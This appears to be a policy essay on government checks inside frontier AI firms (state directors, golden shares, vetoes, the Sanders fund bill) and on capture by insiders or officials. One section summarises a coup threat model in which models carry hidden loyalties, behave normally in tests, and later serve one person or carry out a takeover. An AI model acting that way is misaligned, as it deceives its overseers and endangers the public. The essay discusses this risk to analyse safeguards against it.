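# Government checks inside AI firms and the risk that officials use them to take control

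## The two kinds of capture and the checks in dispute

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few founders and executives run each firm. Some people who study these firms worry that such a small group could one day use its firm's models to seize power, so they want government checks inside the companies. Under their proposals, officials might choose a director, hold a share that carries a veto, vet the members of a security committee or decide whether a new model may go on sale.

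Any such check has to be strong to work. A founder can ignore a director who has no allies on the board, and can wait out a veto that lapses. But a minister can misuse a power strong enough to stop a determined founder, and the minister who holds it in ten years may have little in common with the one who asked for it.

An AI firm can be captured in two ways. *Capture by insiders* happens when founders, executives or a small group of staff use the firm's AI to seek power for themselves, beyond the control of the board, shareholders and the law. *Capture by officials* happens when people in government office gain effective control of a firm's decisions and use it for their own political ends. Officials can influence a firm without capturing it, as when a regulator makes it fix a dangerous fault for the public's benefit. But a minister who can make the firm hand over the chat records of opposition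 politicians, and does so, has captured it, even if the state owns no shares. The concern here is with incumbents, the people who hold office now, because their interests can differ from those of the state as a lasting institution. Both kinds of capture can happen at once, since a founder and a president who each want more power may help each other.

The phrase "state capture" usually means the reverse of capture by officials. It comes from research on the former communist countries, where Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day*, found that some firms had shaped the rules of the game in ways that benefited themselves and did considerable harm to everyone else. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* defines the term as the efforts of firms to bend laws, policies and regulations their way by illicit means. According to R4D's *State Capture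 Matters*, many scholars now count state actors among the possible captors too. Even in this broader usage, the thing captured is the state, whereas capture by officials means taking control of a firm.

### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board decides major questions and hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. Shareholders who dislike a decision can replace the directors, but they cannot normally make the decision themselves. For instance, the articles of association of Britoil, a British oil company, gave management to the directors "to the exclusion of the company in general meeting", meaning the assembled shareholders.

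Those articles (called a charter in the US) set the company's basic rules, and they can give some owners more rights than others. They can give one shareholder ten votes per share, the right to name a director, or a veto over a sale. Founders often use such clauses to keep control of a firm after selling most of it, and a government can use them too.

On paper, then, whoever controls a majority of a firm's board controls the firm. In practice, control can be less clear-cut, as it was at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November amid questions about national security. Six days later the chairman announced that the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to the chronology in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. President Trump had been calling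 for the reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said afterwards, in an interview quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reported that Nvidia acknowledged its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and had relied on it to conclude that Huang posed no security risk.

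Trump had no seat on that board and no vote in the meeting. It is hard to tell how much he influenced the decision, because there was other pressure to bring Huang back. Staff and investors had signed a petition for his return, and the stock market had just had one of its worst weeks since 2008. Action News Jax also recalls an earlier reversal at OpenAI in 2023, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after employees revolted. Neither episode amounts to capture, but both show that directors with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still be pressured into reversing the decision, by employees in Altman's case and partly by the White House in Huang's.

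### What each instrument lets its holder do

Six instruments come up again and again in the dispute.

| Instrument | What it is | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| State-nominated director | A board member whom a government, or a body under its control, chooses | Read the board's papers, argue, and cast one vote, including on who runs the firm |
| Golden share | A share, often of trivial value, with special rights | Veto listed acts such as a takeover; under some articles, name a director |
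| Board security committee with cleared members | A committee of directors who need a government clearance to serve | Oversee sensitive work and, if the board allows it, stop that work; the agency that grants clearances limits who can serve |
| Party organisation | A unit of the Chinese Communist Party inside a company | Anything from running a small cell of members to sharing in management |
| Approval power | A legal or practical power to permit or forbid a company's act | Stop a sale, a plant closure or the release of a model, or attach conditions to it |
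| Direction power | A legal power to order a company to do something | Require an act that the company would not have chosen, sometimes in secret |

Each of these instruments gives officials some combination of four rights: to know what the firm is doing, to block it, to appoint the people who decide, and to command the firm. The combination can vary even between instruments with the same name, so some give officials much more power than others.

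A right to know is the mildest check because it does not by itself let an official change what a firm does. But an official who learns what the firm is training, or who its customers are, can still leak the information to a rival or use it to pick targets for an investigation.

A right to block gives an official more power, but only to stop things. He cannot use a veto to order a firm to build a surveillance tool, but he can withhold consent the firm needs until it gives him something else. The more the firm needs his consent, the more he can demand. For an AI company, few consents matter more than permission to release its newest model. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the United States government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026 over a reported way around its safeguards, without offering evidence or specifics.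 The article criticizes the confusion over who had the authority to decide, and does not accuse officials of bargaining. But when it is unclear who holds an approval power or what test they must apply, officials have a good deal of room to bargain.

Golden shares are the classic blocking right. They date from the British privatisations of the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to private investors but wanted to be able to block later buyers. Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, lists eight such shares held by the government by July 1985, and Hansard's *golden shares* entry lists twelve by December 1987, including those in British Telecom, British Gas and Rolls-Royce. The usual terms were modest, as a minister described them in Hansard (1996). No one could hold more than 15 per cent of the company or change that rule without the government's written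 consent, and the government could redeem its share at any time for the face value, usually £1. The share carried no vote at general meetings and no say in daily business, although some, mainly where defence or security was at stake, had further clauses on the choice of chief executive and directors or on the sale of major assets. Some also had an end date. A minister explained in Hansard (1986) that Jaguar's share, issued in 1984 to protect the carmaker in its "formative years", would lapse at the end of 1990. According to the list in Hansard, the government no longer held golden shares in British Telecom, British Steel, Jaguar or the regional water and electricity companies by 2000.

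The share in Britoil, which the energy secretary Nigel Lawson set up in 1982, was far stronger than those terms suggest. Once anyone formally offered to buy more than half of the company, or gained control of that much, the government could outvote all other shareholders combined on any resolution. When BP moved to buy Britoil at the end of 1987, the Treasury announced that it would use the share to stop any bidder from gaining control of the board. A right to block a takeover would thus have let the government decide who the directors were once a takeover happened. Lawson, by then chancellor, was asked repeatedly in the Commons how he would use the share. He replied that the government would decide "in the overriding light of the national interest", but promised nothing more specific (Hansard, 1988). One MP on his own side called the power "highly undemocratic". BP still bought the company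 in 1988.

The Britoil case shows how loosely a government can draft such a right, and that the right goes with the office. A later energy secretary told Parliament that only a minister of the Crown or the Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, could hold the Britoil share (Hansard, 1990). Whoever won the next election would have inherited both the share and the job of deciding what the national interest was. Nobody accused Lawson of using Britoil to harm his opponents, and the case is not an example of capture by officials. Governments still use golden shares. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the company, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts, and China has its own form, the special management share.

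The size of a government's stake is a poor guide to its formal say over a company. In 2025 the American government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat or information rights, and had to vote with the board. The British Treasury had more formal say over Britoil with a single share. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026) criticises the Intel terms as far softer than any private investor would accept.

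A right to appoint directors works more slowly than a veto and is harder to limit, because a director votes on everything that comes before the board. Its importance depends mostly on how many directors the state can name. On a board of nine, a single state nominee decides a vote only if the other eight split evenly, while a right to name five gives the state control of the company. Appointment power can also take less obvious forms. If members of a security committee must hold a clearance, the agency that grants clearances can keep a director off the committee, or remove one, without a shareholder vote.

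That matters more as such committees gain power. The Observer article proposes that every company whose work touches national security should have a chief security officer who can stop any shipment or contract, and whom only the committee can hire, pay or remove. The aim is to keep a chief executive with sales to make from controlling the officer. Nvidia formed a committee of this general kind in November 2026 but had its new security chief report to Huang alone, which in Observer's view defeated the purpose. Neither the proposal nor Nvidia's committee requires government clearances. If clearances were required, an official who can influence the committee's membership could gain influence over the officer's power to stop business.

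Command is the broadest of the four rights and the only one that lets an official directly make a firm do something new. It can also be used modestly, to create a right to know. President Biden's 2023 order on AI drew on the Defense Production Act, an American statute of 1950, but only to require developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. According to the Cairo Review, officials might use similar authority to get priority access if a leading firm refused them certain uses. Secret orders carry the greatest risk of abuse, because customers, courts and voters cannot object to orders they do not know about.

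Party organisations do not fit neatly into any of the four rights. A cell that does little but hold meetings may only learn things, while a committee with a say in management can come close to appointing and commanding. Such a committee answers to higher party bodies rather than to the shareholders. The Cairo Review counts these party channels among Beijing's many tools, along with model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and argues that because of these tools China has little need to seize its AI companies outright.

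The same article predicts a three-stage escalation in the United States. The first stage is visibility, through mandatory reporting and testing. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over risky releases. The third is operational integration, in which officials direct some of a firm's capacity and run classified projects with it. These stages correspond fairly well to knowing, blocking and commanding, but none involves the government appointing anyone. If the forecast is right, officials could end up with a great deal of control over AI firms without ever naming a director, which complicates the whole argument about board seats.

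### Four views and where they part

Proposals for a public stake in AI firms multiplied in 2026. A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*), while Altman reportedly suggested a 5 per cent stake (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Most of the debate is about money, but the part about control has produced four positions.

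The first position is that the state belongs inside AI companies. Shareholder votes and board seats would let public officials steer these companies, which The Nation (2026) considers a better reason for public ownership than the dividends. Opponents reply that this influence is itself a reason to worry. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government stakes in technology companies have reliably ended in cronyism and decline, and that even minority stakes are not a safe compromise.

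A third camp accepts that the danger is real and proposes safeguards against it. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* proposes putting any public stake in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The stake's votes would be capped or suspended, and independent fiduciaries would hold any board seats. Others would protect appointees from dismissal.

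The fourth view is that board seats change little either way, because officials can already pressure a firm if they want to. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues for limits on government and takes no position on board seats, but it supplies much of the evidence for this view. The US executive branch imposed export controls on a leading AI company in 2026 with little or no justification, by Cato's account, and a senior official has said that it would probably do so again to a company that does not "cooperate".

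Much of this disagreement is about facts that can be checked. One is whether a director nominated by the state must serve the company or may take instructions from the minister who chose him. Another is whether firms behaved differently when politicians had seats or vetoes in them. It also matters whether a seat gives officials anything that contracts, clearances and export rules do not already give them, and whether a rule against dismissal would stop a president who is determined to dismiss someone.

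The hardest question is whether capture by officials or by a firm's founder would be worse. Capture by officials seems less bad if elections stay fair, because voters can remove a minister but not a founder. But a government that controls the most capable AI models might be able to rig elections.

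## The case for a state check inside AI firms

The case for a state check rests on a claim about how many people it takes to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that in the past nobody could take over a country without a lot of help. A general who orders troops to fire on a parliament needs thousands of soldiers to obey him, and afterwards he needs officials to collect taxes and run the courts. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails.

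AI could let a leader take control without persuading people to cooperate, if robots and AI systems did most of the work of an army or a ministry. A human soldier can recognise an unlawful order and refuse it, but an AI system will refuse only if its developers trained it to, and a leader who controls the training can leave that out.

The people who train a model could also give it a hidden loyalty, making it behave normally in tests but serve one person at a critical moment. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that pass an army's security checks and later carry out a coup for the head of the company that built them. AI firms already use current models to help build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty might pass from one model to its successors without anyone else at the firm noticing.

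Even if no model has hidden loyalties, a few people might have sole use of the best one, because a firm has each new model before its customers do. If that model is far better than any human at hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion, whoever can use it has an advantage over everyone else, possibly including the government.

Davidson and his co-authors see heads of state and military officials as dangerous, as well as company leaders. The power to replace soldiers with obedient machines lies mainly with governments. They ask firms to audit models for hidden loyalties and to share access with several outside parties. They want governments to oversee frontier AI firms more closely, but also to adopt principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government could take these steps without holding a seat on any firm's board.

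All of this is a forecast, and much depends on how far armies and firms come to rely on AI. But it helps explain why some people want a check inside the firm. A regulator who tests models before they go on sale may never see one that a founder keeps for himself, while a director might hear of it much earlier. Board papers would probably not reveal a hidden loyalty, though, since a founder who had planted one would be unlikely to report it. To find it, the director would need the power to send in technical auditors.

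### Why the firms' own checks may fail

AI firms have built some checks of their own, and if those worked, there would be less need for a state check. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both firms raise billions of dollars from investors but let certain people put the firm's mission, that AI should benefit humanity, ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter call these people self-appointed mission guardians and "agents without principals". At OpenAI, shareholders cannot replace the guardians as they could ordinary directors.

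Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing by standing up to investors, founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Their first example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

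Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 went much the same way. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors apparently dismissed him partly over safety. Fried and Reiter recount that 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in the revolt that brought him back. All but one of the original directors then left. Some of the researchers best known for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may well have made OpenAI less safe. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune (2026). If so, they also lacked reliable information about the man they were supposed to oversee.

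A state-nominated director might have done a little better, because a board with the government behind it is harder to push out, but a government cannot make 700 people stay in their jobs either. The revolt also shows that the staff had enough power to bring a chief executive back, and they could have used that power to stop one. If AI models come to do most of their work, the staff will have less power and more will depend on the board.

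In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors, can veto major transactions, and can block actions that affect safety and security. These are strong formal rights, but the Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so largely the same people run the business and oversee it.

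At Anthropic, the guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the company's board. Under a clause that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, a super-majority of stockholders can terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed, although the full details are not public. Fried and Reiter see the clause as a sensible protection for investors, because it should deter trustees from doing too much. But it also makes the trust a weaker safeguard against capture by insiders. If the trustees blocked a founder's project that promised enormous profits, the stockholders who stood to gain could vote to terminate the trust.

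These checks are also voluntary. Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that guardians at one or two firms do society little good if rivals rush to take the business those firms turn down. This is probably the best argument in their paper for state action, because a government can bind every firm in its country. However, their evidence comes from only three firms, one of which is an ice cream maker rather than an AI firm, and they do not propose state-nominated directors.

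### The proposals of 2026

The most detailed plan is Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from large AI models, AI data centres, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of it. Firms with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Sanders calls the share transfer a one-time tax, but a company that issued more shares later would owe the fund a matching number, so the new shares would not dilute the public's half.

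The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any class that gives a founder extra votes. A founder with 60 per cent of the votes would drop to 30 per cent and could no longer win a shareholder vote alone. The fund, with exactly half of the votes, could block any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

It is less clear how many board seats the government would get. In his op-ed announcing the plan, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised it "equal representation" on each board. But his bill requires the fund to take as many seats as its shares entitle it to. That could be well over half, because in many companies the candidates with the most votes win, and a shareholder with half the votes would beat the others unless nearly all of them voted for the same candidates. At OpenAI, the fund might get no seats, because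 the Foundation appoints every director. That would depend on whether the Foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a class of shares, since the fund would receive half of that class.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and choose its directors. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House supply. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Senator Bernie Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But when one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write every list. For five of the seven posts, they would have to consult a senior member of the other party.

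The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost shareholders money. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter. Preventing a seizure of power is not among the five goals, although a director could reasonably count it as public safety. Sanders wrote the bill mostly to address wealth and corporate power, and it is only loosely suited to the danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes.

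The bill had no number when Sanders released it, and according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the Senate campaign Abdul for Senate supports Sanders's effort but would go further by reserving a bare majority of the seats at every frontier AI company for directors elected by the public or appointed by public authorities. These directors could not return to jobs at major technology companies afterwards, which would give them less reason to please the firms they oversee.

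OpenAI's proposal of a 5 per cent stake is far more modest. The company was in early talks about it in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Moon reports that Altman wanted Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to give up similar stakes, possibly to a fund like Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a dividend. Any deal would need congressional approval. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman had floated public equity before, but without the board positions that Sanders wants. A 5 per cent stake without board seats might bring the public some money, but it would do little to restrain a founder.

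President Trump has been friendly to the idea but has not committed to it. In June he said officials would "look into" public holdings in AI companies. Around the beginning of October, three months after the OpenAI talks became public, TIME asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as his administration had done with Intel. He answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

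It is unclear which companies the administration has talked to. Trump said he had discussed "partnerships" with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to American Action Forum's *AI*, but a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about government ownership. American Action Forum, which opposes both Trump's idea and Sanders's, says Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold OpenAI's shares, and decide how the fund could invest and sell.

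### The argument from democracy

Sanders's main argument for public control is democratic. He writes that the fate of humanity must not be "decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". If AI is going to change everyone's work and safety, everyone has some claim to a say in it. Citizens can vote against a president or senator who they think is taking reckless risks, but they have no vote on a company's directors, so they can do very little if they think the same of Altman.

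OpenAI accepts much of this, at least in principle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it published, says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Yet OpenAI's proposal would give the government little more than a right to information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the firm could release the model anyway. Someone who takes the democratic argument seriously could fairly object that the firm would still decide whether to release the model.

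Under most of these plans, voters would not choose the directors, which weakens the argument. Appointed directors would answer to the public only through the government. Under Sanders's bill, voters elect the president and Congress, who choose the commissioners, who choose the directors. A voter angry about one decision at Anthropic could vote against her senator over it at the next election, but she would have to weigh it with everything else the senator had done. Abdul for Senate's plan allows direct elections, which would avoid some of this problem.

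The commissioners' protection from dismissal makes the problem worse. It should stop a president from controlling them, but it also stops a newly elected president from replacing them just because voters rejected their policies. If Congress dropped the protection, the directors would respond to election results sooner, but only because the president could dismiss the commissioners who choose them.

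## The case that such checks hand officials control of the firm

Critics of these plans worry less about founders than about what a president could do with a seat or a veto. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases its case against even minority government stakes on European history.

Its best example is Renault. In April 2015 the French carmaker's board asked shareholders to keep one vote per share. A French law would otherwise give double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state. The economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent, and blocked the resolution. R Street concludes that the usual checks on political interference fail when a government is both shareholder and regulator.

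Airbus began as a joint venture between European governments, and politicians got involved in decisions about its factories. After the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's plants would lose jobs. The chief executive called political interference "a poison". R Street's other case is Deutsche Telekom, which is partly owned by the German state. The company lobbied for rules to protect its old copper network while German broadband fell behind.

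These stakes were ordinary shareholdings, though R Street calls them golden shares, and the French state had to buy more shares to win its vote. Airbus also grew into a serious rival to Boeing, as R Street acknowledges, and Deutsche Telekom seems to have used its friends in government more than they used it. The officials' meddling fell well short of capture, since they wanted ordinary things, such as jobs at home, and none of them turned a company against political opponents.

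When news broke in July 2026 that OpenAI had offered the government a stake in the company, the Wall Street Journal published an editorial calling the offer a "Faustian bargain". Hindustan Times carried it as *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*. Such a deal could appeal to OpenAI, which planned to spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030 but was taking in only about $2 billion a month. A government with a stake might approve the company's models faster, give it permits and contracts, and rescue it if it failed. In return, the Journal expected politicians to intervene whenever one of the company's decisions became controversial. Altman could not rely on promises from the Trump White House, because a later president would inherit the precedent.

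Other critics expect control to arrive gradually. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes a government that regulates a firm, buys from it, subsidises it and owns shares in it, until it is hard to tell public decisions from private ones. No official would have to announce a takeover, which may be why The Cairo Review finds that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The Trump administration's holdings have grown quickly. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, counted stakes in more than 20 companies in June. The number was 41 by the start of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

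The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that a government that shares in a firm's profits "inevitably" comes to help direct the firm. An economic theory of how politicians influence firms suggests that "inevitably" is too strong.

### What politicians and managers bargain over

Shleifer and Vishny (1994) argue in *Politicians and Firms* that state-owned companies employ so many people they don't need because politicians want the support of the people who get the jobs. Politicians want private firms to hire extra people for the same reason, so the two economists asked what difference ownership makes.

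An ordinary share combines two kinds of rights. *Control rights* let their holder decide what the firm does, and *cash-flow rights* are a claim on its profits. A politician can control a firm through regulation without owning any of it, and a state can be entitled to all of a firm's profits while managers make the decisions. A golden share gives its holder some control and almost no cash flow. OpenAI's proposed 5 per cent stake, without board seats, would give its holder a claim on profits but almost no control.

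In the model, a politician wants the firm to hire *L* unneeded workers at a wage of *w* each. Their support is worth *B(L)* to him. He can offer the firm a subsidy from the Treasury, which costs taxpayers *T* after the Treasury has taken its share of the firm's profits and costs. It costs him *C(T)* in political trouble, usually less than *T* because the money isn't his. The manager may also pay him a bribe, *b*, which is negative if the politician bribes the manager. Each side's gain is then:

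Politician: *B(L) − C(T) + b*

Manager: *απ + T − wL − b*

Here *π* is the firm's profit before it hires anyone it doesn't need, and *α* is the fraction of profits that belongs to the manager and private shareholders, whom the model treats as one person.

If the manager controls the firm, he starts by hiring no unneeded workers, but the politician can still get some hired by offering subsidies in return, without a bribe. If the politician controls the firm, he can order it to hire until its owners have no profit left. The manager wants to bargain for fewer workers, but the politician already decides both the jobs and the subsidy, so the manager can offer him only a bribe.

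If both sides could rely on bribes, control of the firm would affect who paid whom, but not hiring. The manager would pay the politician to give up any job that cost the firm more than it was worth to the politician, and the politician would pay the manager to create any job that was worth more to him than it cost the firm. But bribes are illegal, and no court will enforce a deal based on one, so a politician who takes money to drop a demand can make it again a week later. Shleifer and Vishny find that, without bribes, a firm hires fewer unneeded workers when its manager has control. It also gets a larger subsidy, because the politician has to pay for hiring he could otherwise order.

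The model also shows why a politician might prefer regulating a private firm to owning it. If a state firm hires too many people, the Treasury pays and the finance minister may object, but if a politician forces a private firm to do so, its shareholders pay. A politician with control therefore does best when private investors own the profits. This supports the critics' fear of golden shares, which give officials power over a company while other people bear the costs.

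Shleifer and Vishny's model gives less support to the fear of a small stake without votes. If managers keep control and nobody pays bribes, moving some of the profits to the Treasury changes nothing in the basic version. Ownership starts to matter when they add a "decency" constraint, under which a politician cannot openly subsidise a very profitable firm without a scandal about enriching its owners. This constraint weakens as the state's share of the profits grows. By this reasoning, Sanders's 50 per cent would make it much easier for officials to buy favours with subsidies, while Altman's 5 per cent would hardly matter.

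The constraint also does little to protect firms that lose money, since politicians can say they are saving jobs. Mukunda, in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, reports that OpenAI lost roughly $21 billion from operations in 2025 and had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. Such a firm could gain a lot from official help. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) suggests that AI company owners are open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up.

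The model is limited because it takes the politician's aims as given and assumes that the manager serves shareholders. People worried about capture by insiders doubt that second assumption. The politician's aims also need not be bad. Shleifer and Vishny note that he could be pressing the firm to pollute less. He could also be pressing a founder to give up a secret AI model. Billon and Gillanders (2015) provide some evidence for the theory in *State Ownership and Corruption*. They tested a simplified version and found that firms with more state ownership paid less in bribes, as the theory predicts.

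### How an unused veto can change what a firm does

An official whose only power is a veto can still bargain, because the firm needs his consent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI firm wants to buy a data-centre company in a deal worth 1,000 to it. An official who can veto the deal asks for a favour that would cost the firm 60. The firm thinks he will let the deal through if it agrees, and that there is a 10 per cent chance he will block the deal out of spite if it refuses.

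Refusing costs the firm 100 on average (10 per cent of 1,000), while agreeing costs 60. So the firm agrees, and would do so as long as it put the chance of a spiteful veto above 6 per cent. The official never has to mention the veto. The public record would show that he approved a deal and that the firm changed one of its policies at about the same time, so anyone who later counted vetoes would find none.

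A firm may do what it thinks officials want before they use any right or give any order, which is called *anticipatory compliance*. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* predicts that public stakes would encourage AI companies to spend more time "currying favor with Uncle Sam".

An unused veto is no evidence that an official showed restraint, though it doesn't prove abuse either. The record would look the same whether he never considered abusing the veto or got everything he wanted because he held it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare how firms behave with and without such officials over them, as some econometric studies try to do.

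OpenAI's offer of a stake to the government shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a firm is yielding to official pressure. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* notes that the company made the offer before the government asked for a stake. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, the talks became public soon after the administration had delayed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 and temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. That timing makes the offer look like an attempt to please the officials who decide whether OpenAI can sell its product. But Fortune (2026) reports that Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, long before either action.

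The sequence of events at Intel was more suggestive. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. According to CBS News, Trump announced days later that the government would take a stake of about 10 per cent, and said he had suggested this to Tan, who accepted. The timing alone cannot prove that Tan agreed in order to keep his job.

A firm's willingness to comply also depends on whether it expects more requests. If it expects the official to ask for another 60 before the deal closes, complying will cost 120 in total, so it should refuse at the start and risk losing 100. An official who cannot credibly promise to stop asking may therefore get less, which is also why bribes are hard to rely on. But a firm that doesn't foresee the second request will probably grant both, since each costs less than the 100 it risks by refusing.

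The example also works only if the official can block the deal. A single state-nominated director usually could not, so the firm would have little reason to do him a favour unless it believed he spoke for officials with other powers over it. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against vetoes and approval powers than against a single board seat.

### What an official could want from an AI firm

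An AI firm can give politicians something more useful than the jobs a steelmaker can offer, such as influence over what its models say. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that model design, content policies and acceptable answers could all become political decisions. An official might want a chatbot to avoid questions about a scandal, or to describe his record more kindly. R Street compares this to broadcasting, where the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened television licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. NetChoice, an industry group, says a public stake would give the state "backdoor remote control over the outputs" of AI firms. A stake without votes would not give the state that control by itself, but a threat to withhold approval for a firm's next model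 might.

Officials might also want to use the firm for surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their politics, often expecting privacy. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether a stake in an AI company could become a new version of the data broker loophole, through which American agencies get data on citizens that they could not otherwise obtain. A firm could use its models to search users' conversations for critics of the government, a job that would once have taken a large staff.

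A third possibility is privileged access. An incumbent could ask for the newest model before anyone else has it, or for a version without safeguards, and use it to plan a campaign or break into opponents' computers. A defence ministry can have good reasons to want early access, so such a request might not look suspicious.

Finally, officials might want the firm to deny service to their rivals. If lawyers, newspapers and campaigns come to depend on AI, losing access to the best models could seriously harm an opposition party. The export controls on Fable barred every foreign citizen from using it, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to Deseret News (2026). The stated reason was national security, and nobody has shown that the administration was targeting political opponents. But the controls showed that officials can decide who may use a model.

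Some of these favours would cost the firm much less than paying an unneeded steelworker every month. A small change to a chatbot's instructions, for example, costs almost nothing. If the favour in the earlier example cost 1 instead of 60, the firm would grant it if it thought the chance of a spiteful veto was above 0.1 per cent. The change could also be hard to notice. The cost might be higher if employees leaked the story and customers left, so a firm with independent-minded staff would be harder to pressure.

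The favours would be worth most to an official who feared losing office. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians who compete for votes by handing out jobs want more from firms than a secure dictator does. An incumbent facing defeat could similarly gain a lot from a chatbot that favours him, and might risk a scandal to get it.

### When using a threat is costly

Defenders of state checks can reply that a threat works only if the official can carry it out without much harm to himself. The 10 per cent in the example is the firm's guess at how likely he is to block the deal. If he would face a lawsuit, bad headlines or angry investors, the firm might put the chance at 3 per cent. Refusing would then cost the firm 30 on average, less than the favour would, so it would say no.

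Courts best deter officials from using a veto to take control of a firm when the law lists the grounds for a veto, requires officials to give reasons and lets the firm challenge them quickly. Courts could also block some plans altogether. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that Sanders's proposed share transfer would breach the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation.

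Legal risk seems to have made even Trump hesitate. CBS News reports that he said in November 2026 that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider-trading charges. But he had not ruled it out, and told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The law also did not prevent him from pressing for Huang's return as chief executive without owning any shares. Courts can also be slow. An official who delays a decision may never have to defend a refusal, and a few months' delay can seriously harm a firm whose new model will soon be out of date.

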